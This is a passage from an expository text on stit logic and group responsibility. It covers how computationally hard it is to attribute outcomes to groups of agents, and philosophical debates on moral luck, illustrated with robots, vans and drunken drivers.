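The result depends on which networks of assistance we allow, and Troquard leaves that to the designer of the system. Suppose a strong robot holds the door shut while a weak one pushes beside it to no effect. If we interpret "brings about" as in stit, the strong robot assists the weak one, because it guarantees that the door stays shut if the weak one tries to keep it shut. If a network needs only one arrow, the two count as a group that kept the door shut, even though the weak robot contributed nothing. Requiring every member to help somebody would exclude the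 weak robot.

Troquard's definition also applies only to outcomes that somebody tried to bring about. Neither van tried to cause a crash, so by this definition neither assisted the other and the pair did not act as a group. This seems right for identifying conspirators, but an investigator who wants to know whose choices produced the accident still needs the minimal group, which contains a and b but not the van parked round the corner.

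## Can a computer work out responsibility for groups of agents?

We could find the minimal group behind the vans' crash by hand because there were only four histories. For a large fleet, we would want a program to do it. How hard this is depends on whether the program already has a model of the situation.

In model checking, the program receives a model, a history in it and a formula, and works out whether the formula is true there. An investigator who knows what happened, and what else each agent could have done, has such a model, so attributing responsibility after an event is usually model checking. In satisfiability, the program receives only the formula and decides whether any model makes it true. This can be used to test general laws, because a formula is a law exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. The worst computational results about stit concern satisfiability.

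### Checking a table

Suppose program a runs a pump at high speed, at low speed or not at all, while program b opens or shuts a valve. Running the pump at high speed against a shut valve always makes the pipe leak, and may also flood the room. (The pattern of choices comes from an example in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*.)

| History | Pump (a) | Valve (b) | Leak | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
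| h1 | high | open | no | no |
| h2 | high | shut | yes | yes |
| h3 | high | shut | yes | no |
| h4 | low | open | no | no |
| h5 | low | shut | no | no |
| h6 | off | open | no | no |
| h7 | off | shut | no | no |

Suppose h2 happens. To check whether a group ensured the leak, the computer keeps the rows that match h2 in the columns of the group's members, and checks whether the pipe leaks on all of them. For program a alone, it keeps h1, h2 and h3, and there is no leak on h1. For program b alone, it keeps h2, h3, h5 and h7, and there is no leak on h5. For the pair, it keeps only h2 and h3, and the pipe leaks on both. So the pair ensured the leak, though neither program did so alone. The pair did not ensure the flood, because the room stays dry on h3.

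If a formula has one operator inside another, the computer starts with the innermost part and works outward, adding a column to the table for each part. Each column takes roughly one pass through the table, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the formula and the size of the table.

The computer also has to find the right group, but it doesn't have to try every group. It can start with all the agents and consider them one at a time, dropping an agent whenever the others still in the group ensure the outcome without it. Because a group ensures whatever its subgroups ensure, one pass through the agents always leaves a minimal group (or an empty one, if the outcome was settled). With twenty agents this takes 21 checks, although there are more than a million groups. Listing every minimal group can take much longer. If twenty robots push against a door and any ten are enough to keep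 it shut, there are 184,756 minimal groups.

### When the table is too big

Because the robots' choices are independent, a table for twenty robots with five choices each must have at least 95 trillion rows to cover a single moment. If the robots keep acting indefinitely, the number of histories is infinite. In *A Computationally Grounded Dynamic Logic of Agency*, Herzig, de Lima and colleagues (2012) conclude that checking a stit formula is easy, but that representing the model is infeasible in practice for any non-trivial system.

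They replace the table with a short description that generates it. Each agent has a repertoire of basic facts that it can make true or false. In their example, each of five voters controls whether they vote for candidate A and whether they vote for candidate B, so the whole repertoire has ten entries. The model lets a voter vote for both candidates or neither, so those ten entries stand for 1,024 combinations of choices. If voters 1, 2 and 3 vote for A, they together ensure that A wins, whatever voters 4 and 5 do. No two of them ensure it, because A needs three votes.

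*A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* (Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, 2022) extends this approach to many steps. A fact changes at the next step if an agent that controls it attempts to change it. Agents can also control what other agents attempt. For example, suppose one agent controls the heating, another controls the window, and the first can order the second to close the window. If the first agent turns on the heating and gives the order, the heating is on after one step and the window is closed after two. The first agent ensures that the heating comes on, and one step later the second ensures that the window closes.

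Model checking in this logic is PSPACE-complete, even for formulas about groups, so the running time may still grow exponentially. But the logic leaves out much of what makes attribution difficult. Basic facts never change by themselves, so we can model ice forming on the road only by treating nature as an agent. And whenever a basic fact becomes true, some single agent ensured the change. We would therefore have to define the vans' crash as "a went and b went", because if it were a basic fact, a single agent would have ensured it.

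A short description also doesn't remove the work of examining the combinations. *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) gives complexity results for alternating-time temporal logic, a related logic about what groups can achieve. Model checking for this logic takes polynomial time if the model lists every state and transition, but it is EXPTIME-complete (among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time) for a standard compact description. The difference is partly due to measuring the same amount of work against a shorter input. This also matters when reading De Giacomo and colleagues' results, where a complicated description of the environment was the main obstacle.

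### Laws for individual agents

Suppose a company wants to know, before building anything, whether a proposed rule could ever leave a responsibility gap. It has to consider every possible model, because it has no particular one to check.

Given enough time, a computer can always determine whether a formula about individual agents is satisfiable, meaning true in some model. Balbiani and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete with one agent and NEXPTIME-complete with two or more. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution, here a model, in polynomial time, and in NEXPTIME if the check takes at most exponential time. If a formula of m symbols is satisfiable, it is true in a model with at most 2^m histories, so searching all models up to that size is enough. For a formula of fifty symbols, that limit is more than a quadrillion histories.

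Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved that satisfiability for groups is undecidable when there are three or more agents, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every formula, whether it can be true.

### Everyone except one

The proof treats each agent as a dimension. Suppose three robots each set a dial, and the three settings determine everything that happens. Each history is then a point with three coordinates. Logicians already had a logic for such points, the product logic S5³. In this logic, □₁φ means that φ holds at every point we can reach by changing only the first coordinate, and □₂ and □₃ are defined likewise for the other two.

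Robots 2 and 3 together ensure φ if, given their own settings, φ holds however robot 1 sets its dial. This is what □₁φ means. We can therefore translate any formula of S5³ into group stit by replacing □₁ with [{2,3}], □₂ with [{1,3}] and □₃ with [{1,2}].

The translation still has to account for chance, because several histories in a stit model can have the same dial settings. Herzig and Schwarzentruber add to the translated formula the condition that whenever one of its basic facts is true, all the agents together ensure it. Histories with the same settings then agree on these facts, so we can merge those histories into a single point. Independence guarantees a point for every combination of settings. A formula of S5³ is therefore satisfiable exactly when its translation, with the added condition, is satisfiable.

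Maddux had already proved that S5³ is undecidable. Any program that decided satisfiability for group stit would also decide it for S5³, so no such program can exist. In *Fixing group STIT* (2023), a set of seminar slides, Khaitovich traces the undecidability to tiling problems, which formulas of this kind can encode. In a tiling problem, one must determine whether copies of a given set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover an infinite floor so that touching edges match. No program can do this for every set of tiles.

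Balbiani and colleagues found it intriguing that stit for three *individual* agents is decidable when S5³ is not. The difference lies in how many dials each operator fixes. [1] fixes only robot 1's dial and leaves two free, so it covers a plane of points, whereas [{2,3}] fixes two dials and covers only a line. The law for overlapping groups makes [1]φ equivalent to [{1,2}][{1,3}]φ, so we can describe planes using lines, but we cannot describe lines using only planes. With just two robots there is no difference, because everyone except robot 1 is robot 2, and the two-dimensional product logic is decidable.

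Group stit with three or more agents also has no complete finite list of axioms like Xu's short one, given the usual two rules of inference. If it had one, we could delete the operator [Ag] throughout and get a finite list for S5³, which is impossible.

### Does this matter to an investigator?

Undecidability does not affect the pump and valve, or any other case with a finite table, but it could matter if the record is incomplete. For example, investigators might know some facts about a collision but not everything the robots could have done. They may then ask whether robots a and b brought about the crash in *every* model that fits the facts, which is a question about satisfiability.

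But robots have a limited number of commands, which is enough to make the question decidable. *Ceteris Paribus Structure* shows that if we set a maximum number of choices for each agent, we can translate group stit into a logic whose satisfiability problem is in NEXPTIME. The translation gives each choice a binary number, so three choices need two digits. A group ensures φ if φ holds on every history where its members' digits match those on the actual history. Several histories can have the same digits, so the model can still include chance.

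Undecidability therefore matters mainly to logicians who want laws that hold however many choices the agents have. The practical difficulty for an investigator is the number of combinations.

The absence of a finite list of axioms matters even less for attribution, since checking a formula in a model does not require axioms. Proving a general law does require a method of proof, and S5³ has a complete set of axioms if we allow an unusual rule of inference. Because group stit and product logics of this kind translate into each other, a program can eventually confirm any true law about groups, but it may run forever if the law is false. Trying larger and larger tables will not always find a counterexample, because some satisfiable formulas are true only in infinite models. Schwarzentruber and Semmling (2014), in *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, cite one for S5³ that uses four basic statements.

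### Restricting what we can ask

Schwarzentruber and Semmling look for parts of the language that avoid undecidability. In all three of the fragments they compare, a group operator can apply only to a plain statement such as "there is a crash", and the only further nesting allowed is to put claims of this kind after ◇ ("it is possible that"). The fragments differ in where they allow "not":

| Fragment | Can it deny that something is possible? | Can it put "does not ensure" after ◇? | Fixed number of agents | Any number of agents |
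|---|---|---|---|---|
| dfSTIT | yes | no | NP-complete | in NEXPTIME |
| dfSTIT2 | no | yes | NP-complete | in Σ₃, a class within PSPACE |
| boolSTIT | yes | yes | undecidable with more than three | undecidable |

Much of what we want to say about responsibility fits into dfSTIT. For example, the following formula means that a crash occurred which neither a nor b could have ruled out, so neither is passively responsible on the stricter reading:

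crash ∧ ¬◇[a]¬crash ∧ ¬◇[b]¬crash

In dfSTIT2, we can express the possibility that a and b together ensure a crash which neither ensures alone:

◇([{a,b}]crash ∧ ¬[a]crash ∧ ¬[b]crash)

A safety engineer would want to prove that this cannot happen, but putting "not" in front of the formula takes it out of dfSTIT2 and into boolSTIT. Sergot's prevention test is outside all three fragments because it puts one group operator inside another.

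Schwarzentruber and Semmling include chance by adding nature as an extra agent. Their published translation puts nature into every group, but this must be a mistake, since all the agents together would then ensure every accident. The translation works if nature stays outside the groups.

Another approach is to restrict which groups we can mention. Herzig and Schwarzentruber report that satisfiability is NP-complete if each group contains the one before it, as with a robot, its team and the whole fleet. They conjecture that it is undecidable if the language has three groups that, together with their three pairwise overlaps, make six different sets. The groups {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {4,5} are an example. Nested groups suit a chain of command but not the vans, because neither {a} nor {b} contains the other.

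Khaitovich instead adds an operator meaning that something holds "elsewhere", at a history other than the present one. Ordinary stit formulas cannot fully express the requirement that a group's choice is exactly the overlap of its members' choices. With the new operator, a finite list of axioms is enough, although it again needs unorthodox rules of inference. This helps people write proofs, but it cannot make the logic decidable, because the enlarged language still contains every formula of group stit.

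### Adding time

Most harm takes more than one step to develop, so Boudou and Lorini add the operators "next" and "until" to stit. They also replace its branching histories with concurrent game structures, which AI researchers already use to model interacting agents. These structures resemble the transition diagrams in Sergot's logic, and they allow for chance because the same joint action can lead to several states.

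For individual agents, satisfiability in this logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as for CTL*, the branching-time logic it extends, which has no agents. Boudou and Lorini prove this by constructing an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite trees representing models of a formula, then testing whether it accepts any. The method requires time to pass in separate steps. If we allow groups, satisfiability is undecidable with more than two agents, even when no group has more than two members.

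### Proofs and counterexamples

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) describes a procedure that returns either a proof of a formula or a model in which the formula is false. This gives an investigator more to examine than a yes-or-no answer would. The procedure covers any number of individual agents and their duties, but not groups.

The procedure tests a formula by trying to build a counterexample. For example, a counterexample to the law that every agent ensures whatever is settled, □φ → [i]φ, needs a history where φ is settled but agent i does not ensure it. There must then be a history in i's choice where φ is false. But φ is true on every history if it is settled, so the attempt fails, and its steps form a proof of the law. A counterexample to the converse, [i]φ → □φ, needs a history where i ensures φ and another where φ is false.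 The second history can belong to a different choice of i's, so there is no contradiction and the two histories form a counterexample.

Independence complicates the search because if agent a makes one choice on one history and agent b makes another on a second, the procedure has to add a history where a and b make these choices together. New histories can require further ones, so the search might never end. Lyon and van Berkel therefore check whether the search has begun to repeat itself. Their 2019 procedure guaranteed an answer only when there was a single agent.

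The newer procedure can take a list of facts and duties and work out what else an agent ought to do, whether a planned choice complies with the agent's duties, and whether the agent can still fulfil them all. Lyon and van Berkel accept that such methods may be too slow for real-time decisions.

Proof methods like these can also show what follows from a principle about duty. Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, compare ten versions of the principle that an agent can do whatever it ought to do. One version requires only that the agent can ensure the required result, ◇[i]φ. A stricter version also requires that the agent can ensure the opposite, ◇[i]¬φ. At the junction, each van can prevent a crash but neither can ensure one, so under the stricter version neither van can have a duty to prevent a crash.

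## Should luck in the outcome change the verdict?

Passive responsibility requires that the outcome occurred, so it can depend on luck. A robot that puts a vase outdoors is passively responsible for the vase's being out in the rain if it rains, but not if the weather stays dry, although it did the same thing in both cases. Active responsibility does not vary in this way. If agent i brings about φ, then φ holds on every history in i's choice, and on all of them φ was avoidable. The agent therefore ensures that it brings φ about:

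E_i φ → [i]E_i φ

That law does not hold for passive responsibility or for Sergot's prevention test and chance test, because all three require φ to be true. We introduced these weaker notions to cover agents that cause harm without guaranteeing it. Their drawback is that two agents who make the same choice in the same situation can get different verdicts.

### Control and luck

Philosophers call this problem "moral luck", a term from a pair of 1970s papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) sets out the conflict. It seems that we are open to moral judgement only to the extent that what we are judged for depends on factors under our control, so two people who differ only in factors beyond their control deserve the same judgement. We apply this principle when we stop blaming a woman for stepping on our toes on learning that somebody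 pushed her. But we blame a murderer more than someone who fired the same shot with the same intention and missed because the victim tripped. If we are right to blame the murderer more, there is moral luck.

Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck, which all have counterparts for a delivery robot:

| Kind of luck | What luck affects | Human example | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resultant | how an act turns out | one of two gunmen misses because the victim trips | two robots cut the same corner, and a child is standing behind one of them |
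| Circumstantial | the situations the agent faces | a Nazi collaborator might have lived harmlessly if an employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929 | one robot works in a crowded hospital and its twin in an empty warehouse |
| Constitutive | the agent's character | upbringing and genes make someone timid | the training data make the robot impatient |
| Causal | the earlier events that determine the agent's acts | the traditional problem of free will | the robot's program and sensor readings fix its next move |

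Some philosophers consider the fourth kind redundant, because character and circumstances together already cover it.

Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel, and perhaps to want to make amends. The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take more responsibility for the consequences of one's acts than justice requires. On this view, we may expect more of an unlucky driver than of a lucky one without thinking he acted worse. Similarly, a company whose robot injured someone by pure accident could pay for the treatment without admitting that the robot, or anyone who built it, made a bad choice.

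### The drunken driver

Broersen used stit logic to argue that moral luck in outcomes does not exist. In his example, a man drinks ten beers and drives home very carefully, knowing he is taking a risk. After a kilometre the police stop him, measure 0.15 per cent alcohol in his blood and fine him 300 euros. In a second version, everything is the same for the first kilometre, but then, instead of meeting the police, he hits and kills somebody crossing the road, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter.

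The driver estimates that if he drives home, there is a 0.4 chance that the police will stop him and a 0.1 chance that he will hit someone. He could have avoided both, perhaps by taking a taxi. Broersen also gives him a third choice, which makes these outcomes as likely as possible, so that driving home does not count as an attempt to bring about either.

To represent rules, Broersen adds a violation marker, V, which is a formula that is true wherever somebody has broken a norm. The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed defining "forbidden" as "leads to a violation". Recall that [i ≥ k]φ means that agent i makes a choice which, by its own beliefs, has at least chance k of leading to φ. A moral prohibition on taking such a risk is then:

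□([i ≥ k]φ → [i]V)

In words, whenever the agent makes a choice that it believes has at least chance k of leading to φ, it ensures a violation. For a legal prohibition, Broersen first proposes:

□([i ≥ k]φ → [i](φ → V))

Here, taking the risk leads to a violation only if φ occurs. In the driver's case, the two kinds of evaluation give these results:

| What happens after he drives | Chance, by his estimate | Moral evaluation | Legal evaluation |
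|---|---|---|---|
| He gets home | 0.5 | violation | no violation |
| The police stop him | 0.4 | violation | minor violation |
| He kills someone | 0.1 | violation | serious violation |

All three rows are morally the same because the marker belongs to the choice. If the man gets home, he is lucky that nobody died, but he has still done wrong. Broersen concludes that luck can affect only the legal evaluation, and that we believe in moral luck because we confuse moral and legal evaluation.

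Broersen gives two reasons why outcomes might matter in law even if they do not matter morally. First, a blood test is only evidence of how much risk a driver took, so a worse outcome will always raise the suspicion that the risk was greater. Second, the law has to regulate a whole society, and a fine of 300 euros for a death would send the wrong signal to other drivers. He admits that this involves some "scapegoat justice".

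The formulas alone do not establish his conclusion. He attaches moral violations to choices by definition, so anyone who believes in moral luck will say that he has left out part of the moral evaluation. The support for his view comes from the explanation of why the law would differ from morality. His picture of the law is also too simple, as he partly acknowledges by calling his definitions two extremes. A drunken driver who gets home unnoticed has broken the law in most countries, even though nobody will punish him, so the marker in the legal column seems to represent punishment more than the breaking of a rule. Broersen's legal prohibition on attempts has the same problem, since it yields a violation only if the attempt succeeds, whereas a failed attempt at murder is still a crime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American law usually punishes attempted murder less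 than murder, but the Model Penal Code, a set of model rules for American states, prescribes equal punishment for some attempts and completed crimes.

### A faulty simplification

Broersen says that his legal prohibition is equivalent to a shorter formula, which he adopts as the official definition:

□([i]φ → [i]V)

The chance k has disappeared, and he takes this to mean that only the outcome and the agent's involvement in it matter legally. But the two formulas are not equivalent.

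The longer formula implies the shorter one. An agent that ensures φ also has at least chance k of φ, so by the longer formula it ensures that if φ occurs, there is a violation. Since it also ensures φ, it ensures the violation.

The shorter formula does not imply the longer one. Suppose a person can either take a taxi, which is safe, or drive, with a 0.1 chance of killing someone, and the legal code counts nothing as a violation. Neither choice ensures a death, so the shorter formula's condition is never met and the formula is true. By the official definition, this code forbids taking a 0.1 risk of killing someone, even though a driver who kills someone violates nothing. The longer formula is false, as it should be, because driving carries the risk and can lead to a death without a violation.

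The shorter formula applies only to people who make a death certain, so it doesn't cover the unlucky driver whose case Broersen wanted to explain. We should keep the longer formula, under which a legal violation depends on both the risk and the result. With k set at 0.1, a sober driver who believed the risk was one in a million would not commit a violation, even if someone died.

Broersen simplifies legal obligations in a similar way, and here the result is too strict instead of too lenient. His definition of an obligation to make a choice with at least chance k of φ is:

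□(¬[i]φ → [i]V)

Suppose a drone has to choose a route with at least a 0.9 chance of delivering medicine on time. It chooses a route with a 0.95 chance and arrives on time. Since the route did not guarantee this, the drone did not ensure it, so by the formula it committed a violation. To correct this, we can treat obligations as Broersen first treated prohibitions:

□(¬[i ≥ k]φ → [i](¬φ → V))

The drone now complies. If it had chosen a route with a 0.5 chance, there would be a violation only if the medicine arrived late.

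### Responsible for more, or more responsible?

Michael Zimmerman, a philosopher who rejects moral luck, distinguishes what a person is responsible for from how responsible the person is. On his view, a gunman who hits his victim is responsible for more things than one who misses, because he is responsible for a death, but the two are equally blameworthy.

This distinction fits the logic well. A formula such as φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ determines *what* an agent is responsible for, which naturally depends on what happened. The drunk driver who kills someone is passively responsible for a death because he could have ruled it out by taking a taxi, while the driver whom the police stop is not, because no one died. To compare how blameworthy they are, we can use a formula about the choice alone, such as [i ≥ 0.1]hit, which is true of both drivers.

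The example of the two companies that dump waste into a river gives another reason to keep the two questions apart. Each company is actively responsible for the dead fish only if its own waste was enough to kill them. If it took the waste of both, each is only passively responsible. If neither company knows which is the case, the kind of responsibility depends on a fact that they neither control nor know, and it would be strange to think better or worse of them because of it. The philosopher Matthew Talbert uses cases with this structure to argue that luck in outcomes doesn't affect blame. He accepts that we may need a theory of causation to find out what people are responsible for, but finds it implausible that we need one to find out how blameworthy they are. He reasons that if a person's causal contribution makes no difference to blame, the outcome makes no difference either.

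David Enoch compares moral judgement to judging a basketball coach who must pick a player for the last shot of a tied game. Whether the coach chose rationally depends on the players' chances of scoring, not on whether the ball went in. Enoch adds that we have reason to judge this way because the quality of a decision predicts future behaviour better than a single result does. This reason is especially strong for software. If two robots run the same fixed program and only one has hit a child, the other is just as likely to hit one in the same situation, so it would make no sense to repair only the first.

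Experiments suggest that many people agree with this once they see both cases. In work by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants who read two stories that differed only in the outcome tended to judge both agents equally blameworthy. Other participants read only one of the stories, and those who read the one with the worse outcome assigned more blame. But they also judged the agent more negligent, and this accounted for nearly all of the difference in blame. They seem to have inferred from the harm that the agent had been careless, much as Broersen suggests that people suspect an unlucky driver of having taken a greater risk.

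These results do not prove that luck is morally irrelevant, since a majority can be wrong about morality. They do suggest that reviewers who see only the case in which the robot hit a child may overestimate how carelessly it behaved. An accident investigator could also show them the same decision with a harmless ending, or ask them to assess the decision before they learn how it ended. With software, a record of what the program detected and which options it evaluated may also let reviewers judge its carelessness without guessing from the damage.

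### Luck before the choice

Judging choices instead of outcomes removes only resultant luck. Nagel pointed out that our choices also depend on character and circumstances, which we do not fully control either. If we set aside everything that depends on luck, he wrote, the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

Two copies of an AI agent may differ only in where their owners use them. One operates in a hospital and has to decide every day whether to brake for patients, while the other never encounters anyone. If the program tends to brake late, only the copy in the hospital will make bad choices. That tendency may also come from training that the program did not choose.

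One response is to judge agents by what they would have done. Norvin Richards proposes this for people. Zimmerman goes further and argues that someone who would freely have collaborated with the Nazis is as blameworthy as an actual collaborator, even if they are not responsible for anything in particular. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in an isolated utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated in Nazi Germany, but it seems wrong to blame her as if she had.

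Another difficulty is that we rarely know what people would have done. We can often find out what a program would have done by running a copy in a simulated hospital. This is a good way to decide whether the program is safe to use, but it does not answer Hanna's objection, because a copy in an empty warehouse may be just as dangerous as its twin without having done anything wrong.

Philip Swenson tries to show that unequal circumstances need not be unfair. In his example, Alice comes across a drowning child during a walk, while Claire, on a similar walk, meets nobody. Alice has a 90 per cent chance of rescuing the child. She would deserve 10 units of praise if she did and 90 units of blame if she did not, so on average she can expect to deserve 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 units. Claire can also expect zero, so neither has an advantage before Alice acts. However, the two sides balance only because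 Swenson sets the blame at nine times the praise, and Alice is exactly nine times as likely to rescue the child as not. He would need a reason to think that blame and praise always match an agent's chances in this way.

Other philosophers accept moral luck and reject the principle that we are answerable only for what we control, or at least interpret it less strictly. Michael Moore argues that a gunman who hits his target controls the result in the ordinary sense, even though he does not control the wind. We usually use "luck" to mean something freakish, such as a hurricane that blows the bullet off course. Moore's argument is a useful warning against equating control with ensuring in stit logic, where a gunman does not ensure a death if a sudden wind could save the victim. If the two were the same, the control principle would excuse almost every murderer from responsibility for the death.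 But Moore's distinction does not settle the case of the drunken driver, because a one-in-ten chance is neither freakish nor normal.

Hartman (2018), in *Indirectly Free Actions, Libertarianism, and Resultant Moral Luck*, defends resultant moral luck, the view that luck in outcomes can affect responsibility, by considering people whose character leaves them only one option. Martin Luther is supposed to have refused to recant with the words "Here I stand. I can do no other." If this was literally true, he had no alternative and, in stit terms, brought about nothing by refusing. Yet he seems responsible for his refusal. Many philosophers who believe that free will requires alternatives trace his responsibility back to earlier free choices that formed his character. Hartman argues that an attractive account of how much responsibility carries over from those choices has to accept resultant moral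 luck. Luck might enter because the effect of a choice on one's character is itself an outcome. For example, someone who stops to help a stranger and gets mugged may become less willing to help in future.

Hartman also thinks that blame depends on how much an agent has shaped its own character. In one example, Chuck spends years working towards a murderous character by torturing animals and bullying people. God then creates an exact duplicate, Instant Chuck, with false memories of having done the same. Each takes the last step towards that character and then kills someone. Hartman thinks that they are equally bad but that Chuck deserves more blame, because he did more to make himself what he is.

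A newly installed copy of a trained program resembles Instant Chuck, except that it may not have taken even the last step itself. If we trace responsibility for its behaviour back to the people who trained it, we find that they are subject to luck too. Two teams might use the same training method with different random numbers, and only one might get a program that brakes late. If both tested their programs equally carelessly, it seems fair to criticise them equally, though only one is responsible for a dangerous product.

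### Rules that leave nothing to luck

People who write rules for machines can sometimes avoid the problem. Robert Craven and Marek Sergot proposed a test in 2008 for regulations and for specifications of computer systems, which they call "absence of moral luck". Let comply_i be true on a transition if agent i obeys the rules that apply to it. The rules pass the test if the following formula is true on every transition:

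comply_i → [i]comply_i

A rule passes this test if, whenever the agent complies, its own act ensured that it complied, regardless of other agents, the weather and accidents. Craven and Sergot treat the test as optional, since there may be good reasons to adopt a rule that fails it.

The formula excludes bad luck too, although it seems to exclude only good luck. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on one transition but would have complied on another with the same action. On the second transition, the agent complies without ensuring compliance, so the rule fails the test. A rule therefore passes exactly when each of the agent's choices either always complies with it or always violates it.

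Two rules could apply to the robot with the vase, which starts indoors in dry weather. The first prohibits the vase from being outside in the rain, and the second requires the robot to leave it indoors.

| What happens | "Not outside in the rain" | "Leave it indoors" |
|---|---|---|
| Vase stays in, dry | complies | complies |
| Vase stays in, rain | complies | complies |
| Vase goes out, dry | complies by luck | violates |
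| Vase goes out, rain | violates | violates |

The first rule fails the test because a robot that puts the vase out obeys the rule only if it doesn't rain. The second rule passes because compliance depends only on the robot's choice. Moving the violation from the outcome to the choice in effect replaces a legal prohibition of Broersen's kind with a moral one.

But the second rule also forbids putting the vase out on a day that turns out to be dry. This hardly matters for a vase, but a rule that forbade every choice with some risk of injury would stop delivery robots from making any deliveries. A better rule might forbid only choices whose risk exceeds a limit. It would pass the test provided the limit applies to the risk of the choice itself. But then somebody has to set the limit and estimate the risks. The first rule leaves that work to the robot, which can check the forecast and decide.

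### Two senses of "ought implies can"

The absence of moral luck is closely related to the principle that an agent can do whatever it ought to do. Sergot distinguishes two versions of this principle.

Agent i ought to achieve φ, written O_i φ, if φ holds on every transition from the present state on which i complies:

O_i φ means □(comply_i → φ)

In the first version of the principle, whatever an agent ought to achieve must be possible. In the second, the agent must have a choice that ensures it:

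1. O_i φ → ◇φ
2. O_i φ → ◇[i]φ

Complying is something the agent ought to achieve, by the definition of O_i. The first version therefore holds for all φ exactly when compliance is possible, ◇comply_i, and the second exactly when the agent can ensure compliance, ◇[i]comply_i. The rule against leaving the vase outside in the rain fails only the test for luck. It satisfies both versions because the robot can leave the vase indoors.

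The cyclists, who crash if one swerves left and the other right, are in a harder position. Sergot requires cyclist a to avoid a crash. The results depend on whether b could depart from its program and swerve right (the "explicit protocol" model) or can only swerve left (the "actual" model). We can also change the rule a must follow.

| Model | Rule for a | Can a comply? | Can a ensure that it complies? | Is luck absent? |
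|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit protocol | avoid a crash | yes | no | no |
| Actual | avoid a crash | yes | yes | yes |
| Explicit protocol | avoid a crash if b follows its program | yes | yes | no |
| Explicit protocol | swerve left | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, each of a's choices includes a transition with a crash and one without, so a can obey the rule only by luck. In the second row, swerving left ensures safety and swerving right ensures a crash. But the model does not represent whether a knows what b will do, so a rule can pass the test even if a has to guess how to comply with it.

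In the third row, agent a can be certain of complying by swerving left. But it can also swerve right and avoid a crash only because b unexpectedly departs from its program, so some luck remains. The rule in the last row removes this luck by prescribing an action instead of an outcome. If b has to follow the same rule and both obey, they will not crash, and if only a obeys, it has complied even if they crash.

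We could also apply the rule against crashing to the two cyclists as a pair. Their choices together determine whether they crash, so the pair complies only by ensuring that there is no crash, and luck again plays no part. But if they crash, we know only that the pair broke the rule, and we still have to decide how to judge each cyclist.

Sergot describes absence of moral luck as stronger than both versions of "ought implies can", but this holds only if the rule can be obeyed. If no transition complies with a rule, the formula for absence of luck is trivially true because its condition is never met. A rule that required a robot to be in two places at once would satisfy it, so anyone checking a set of rules should also check that compliance is possible. If it is, and luck is absent, the agent can ensure compliance, because any transition on which it complies belongs to a choice that always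 complies.

Even with this addition, a rule can pass the test when another agent can prevent compliance. In another of Sergot's examples, agent a has to move a vase inside from outdoors. Agent b can move it to a third place instead, and they cannot both move it at once. If a moves the vase inside, a ensures compliance, and if a doesn't, a ensures a violation, so luck plays no part. But when b moves the vase, b brings about a's violation, since a can no longer comply in that step. The model contains no transition on which a tries to move the vase and fails because b got there first. If we add one, a's attempt sometimes leads to compliance and sometimes doesn't, and the rule fails the test. As with the narrow doorway, describing only what agents achieve can hide how they depend on one another.

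### Looking forward and looking back

Horty's theory of duty contains another way to separate luck from what an agent should have done. Meder (2018), in *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck*, retells Horty's example of two drivers who approach each other on a one-lane road and cannot communicate. Each can swerve or continue, and they collide if both do the same thing. Suppose both continue, and one wakes up in hospital.

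Horty defines two kinds of "ought". Under the first, the driver compares the choices without knowing what the other driver will do. Swerving is better if the other driver continues and worse if the other driver swerves, so it is false that the driver ought to have swerved. Under the second, we hold the other driver's actual choice fixed. The other driver continued, so swerving would have avoided the collision, and the driver ought to have swerved.

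The second "ought" expresses what the driver may reasonably think in the hospital bed. It resembles Williams's agent-regret, and it depends on luck, because continuing would have been right in this sense if the other driver had swerved. The first "ought" does not vary with what the other driver actually does, and Horty considers it the relevant one for blame. The same distinction is useful after an accident between robots, because an engineer who says that a robot "should have" turned left may mean only that turning left would have avoided the accident.

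### Counting violations by computer

Meder also tested cases of moral luck using Isabelle/HOL, a program for stating definitions and checking proofs. Meder combined a stit logic that includes time with input/output logic, which derives obligations from a list of facts and a list of conditional norms. An agent has violated an obligation if the facts imply that it did not do what was obligatory.

In Meder's version of the drunken drivers, both are too drunk to drive carefully, but a child runs into the road in front of only one of them. Three norms apply to each driver: do not kill or hurt anyone, always drive carefully, and stay where you are if you cannot drive carefully. The proof assistant Isabelle proved that the expected obligations follow for the driver who hits the child. Comparing the obligations with the facts, Meder finds that this driver violated both the obligation to drive carefully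 and the obligation not to kill or hurt anyone, while the other driver violated only the obligation to drive carefully.

Neither driver's list of violations includes the norm to stay where they were, even though that norm most directly concerns their choice. It is missing because the facts include that they drove, but not that someone who drives away does not stay. If we add this, each driver has one more violation. The difference between them remains, because it comes entirely from the norm against killing and hurting.

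In a second test, the verdict depends on which norms we include. Two assassins each pull the trigger, but one of the guns does not work. If the only norm is that one must not kill, the assassin with the working gun violates it and the other violates nothing, which would be an absurd moral assessment of the second assassin. If we add a norm against pulling the trigger, both assassins violate that one, and only the successful assassin also violates the norm against killing. The logic can represent judgements based on outcomes, on choices or on both, but it does not determine which norms are right.

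Meder holds that such a logic can capture only resultant luck, because it cannot represent an agent's character or circumstances. This seems too pessimistic about circumstances, since a branching model can include earlier moments. Suppose an operator sends a robot either to a hospital or to an empty warehouse, and the robot must later decide whether to brake. Its arrivals at the two places are different moments in the same tree, and the robot does not control which it reaches. We can state in the logic that only the operator brought it about that the robot was in the hospital. Character is harder to represent, because the model contains an agent's options but not its tendency to choose one over another.

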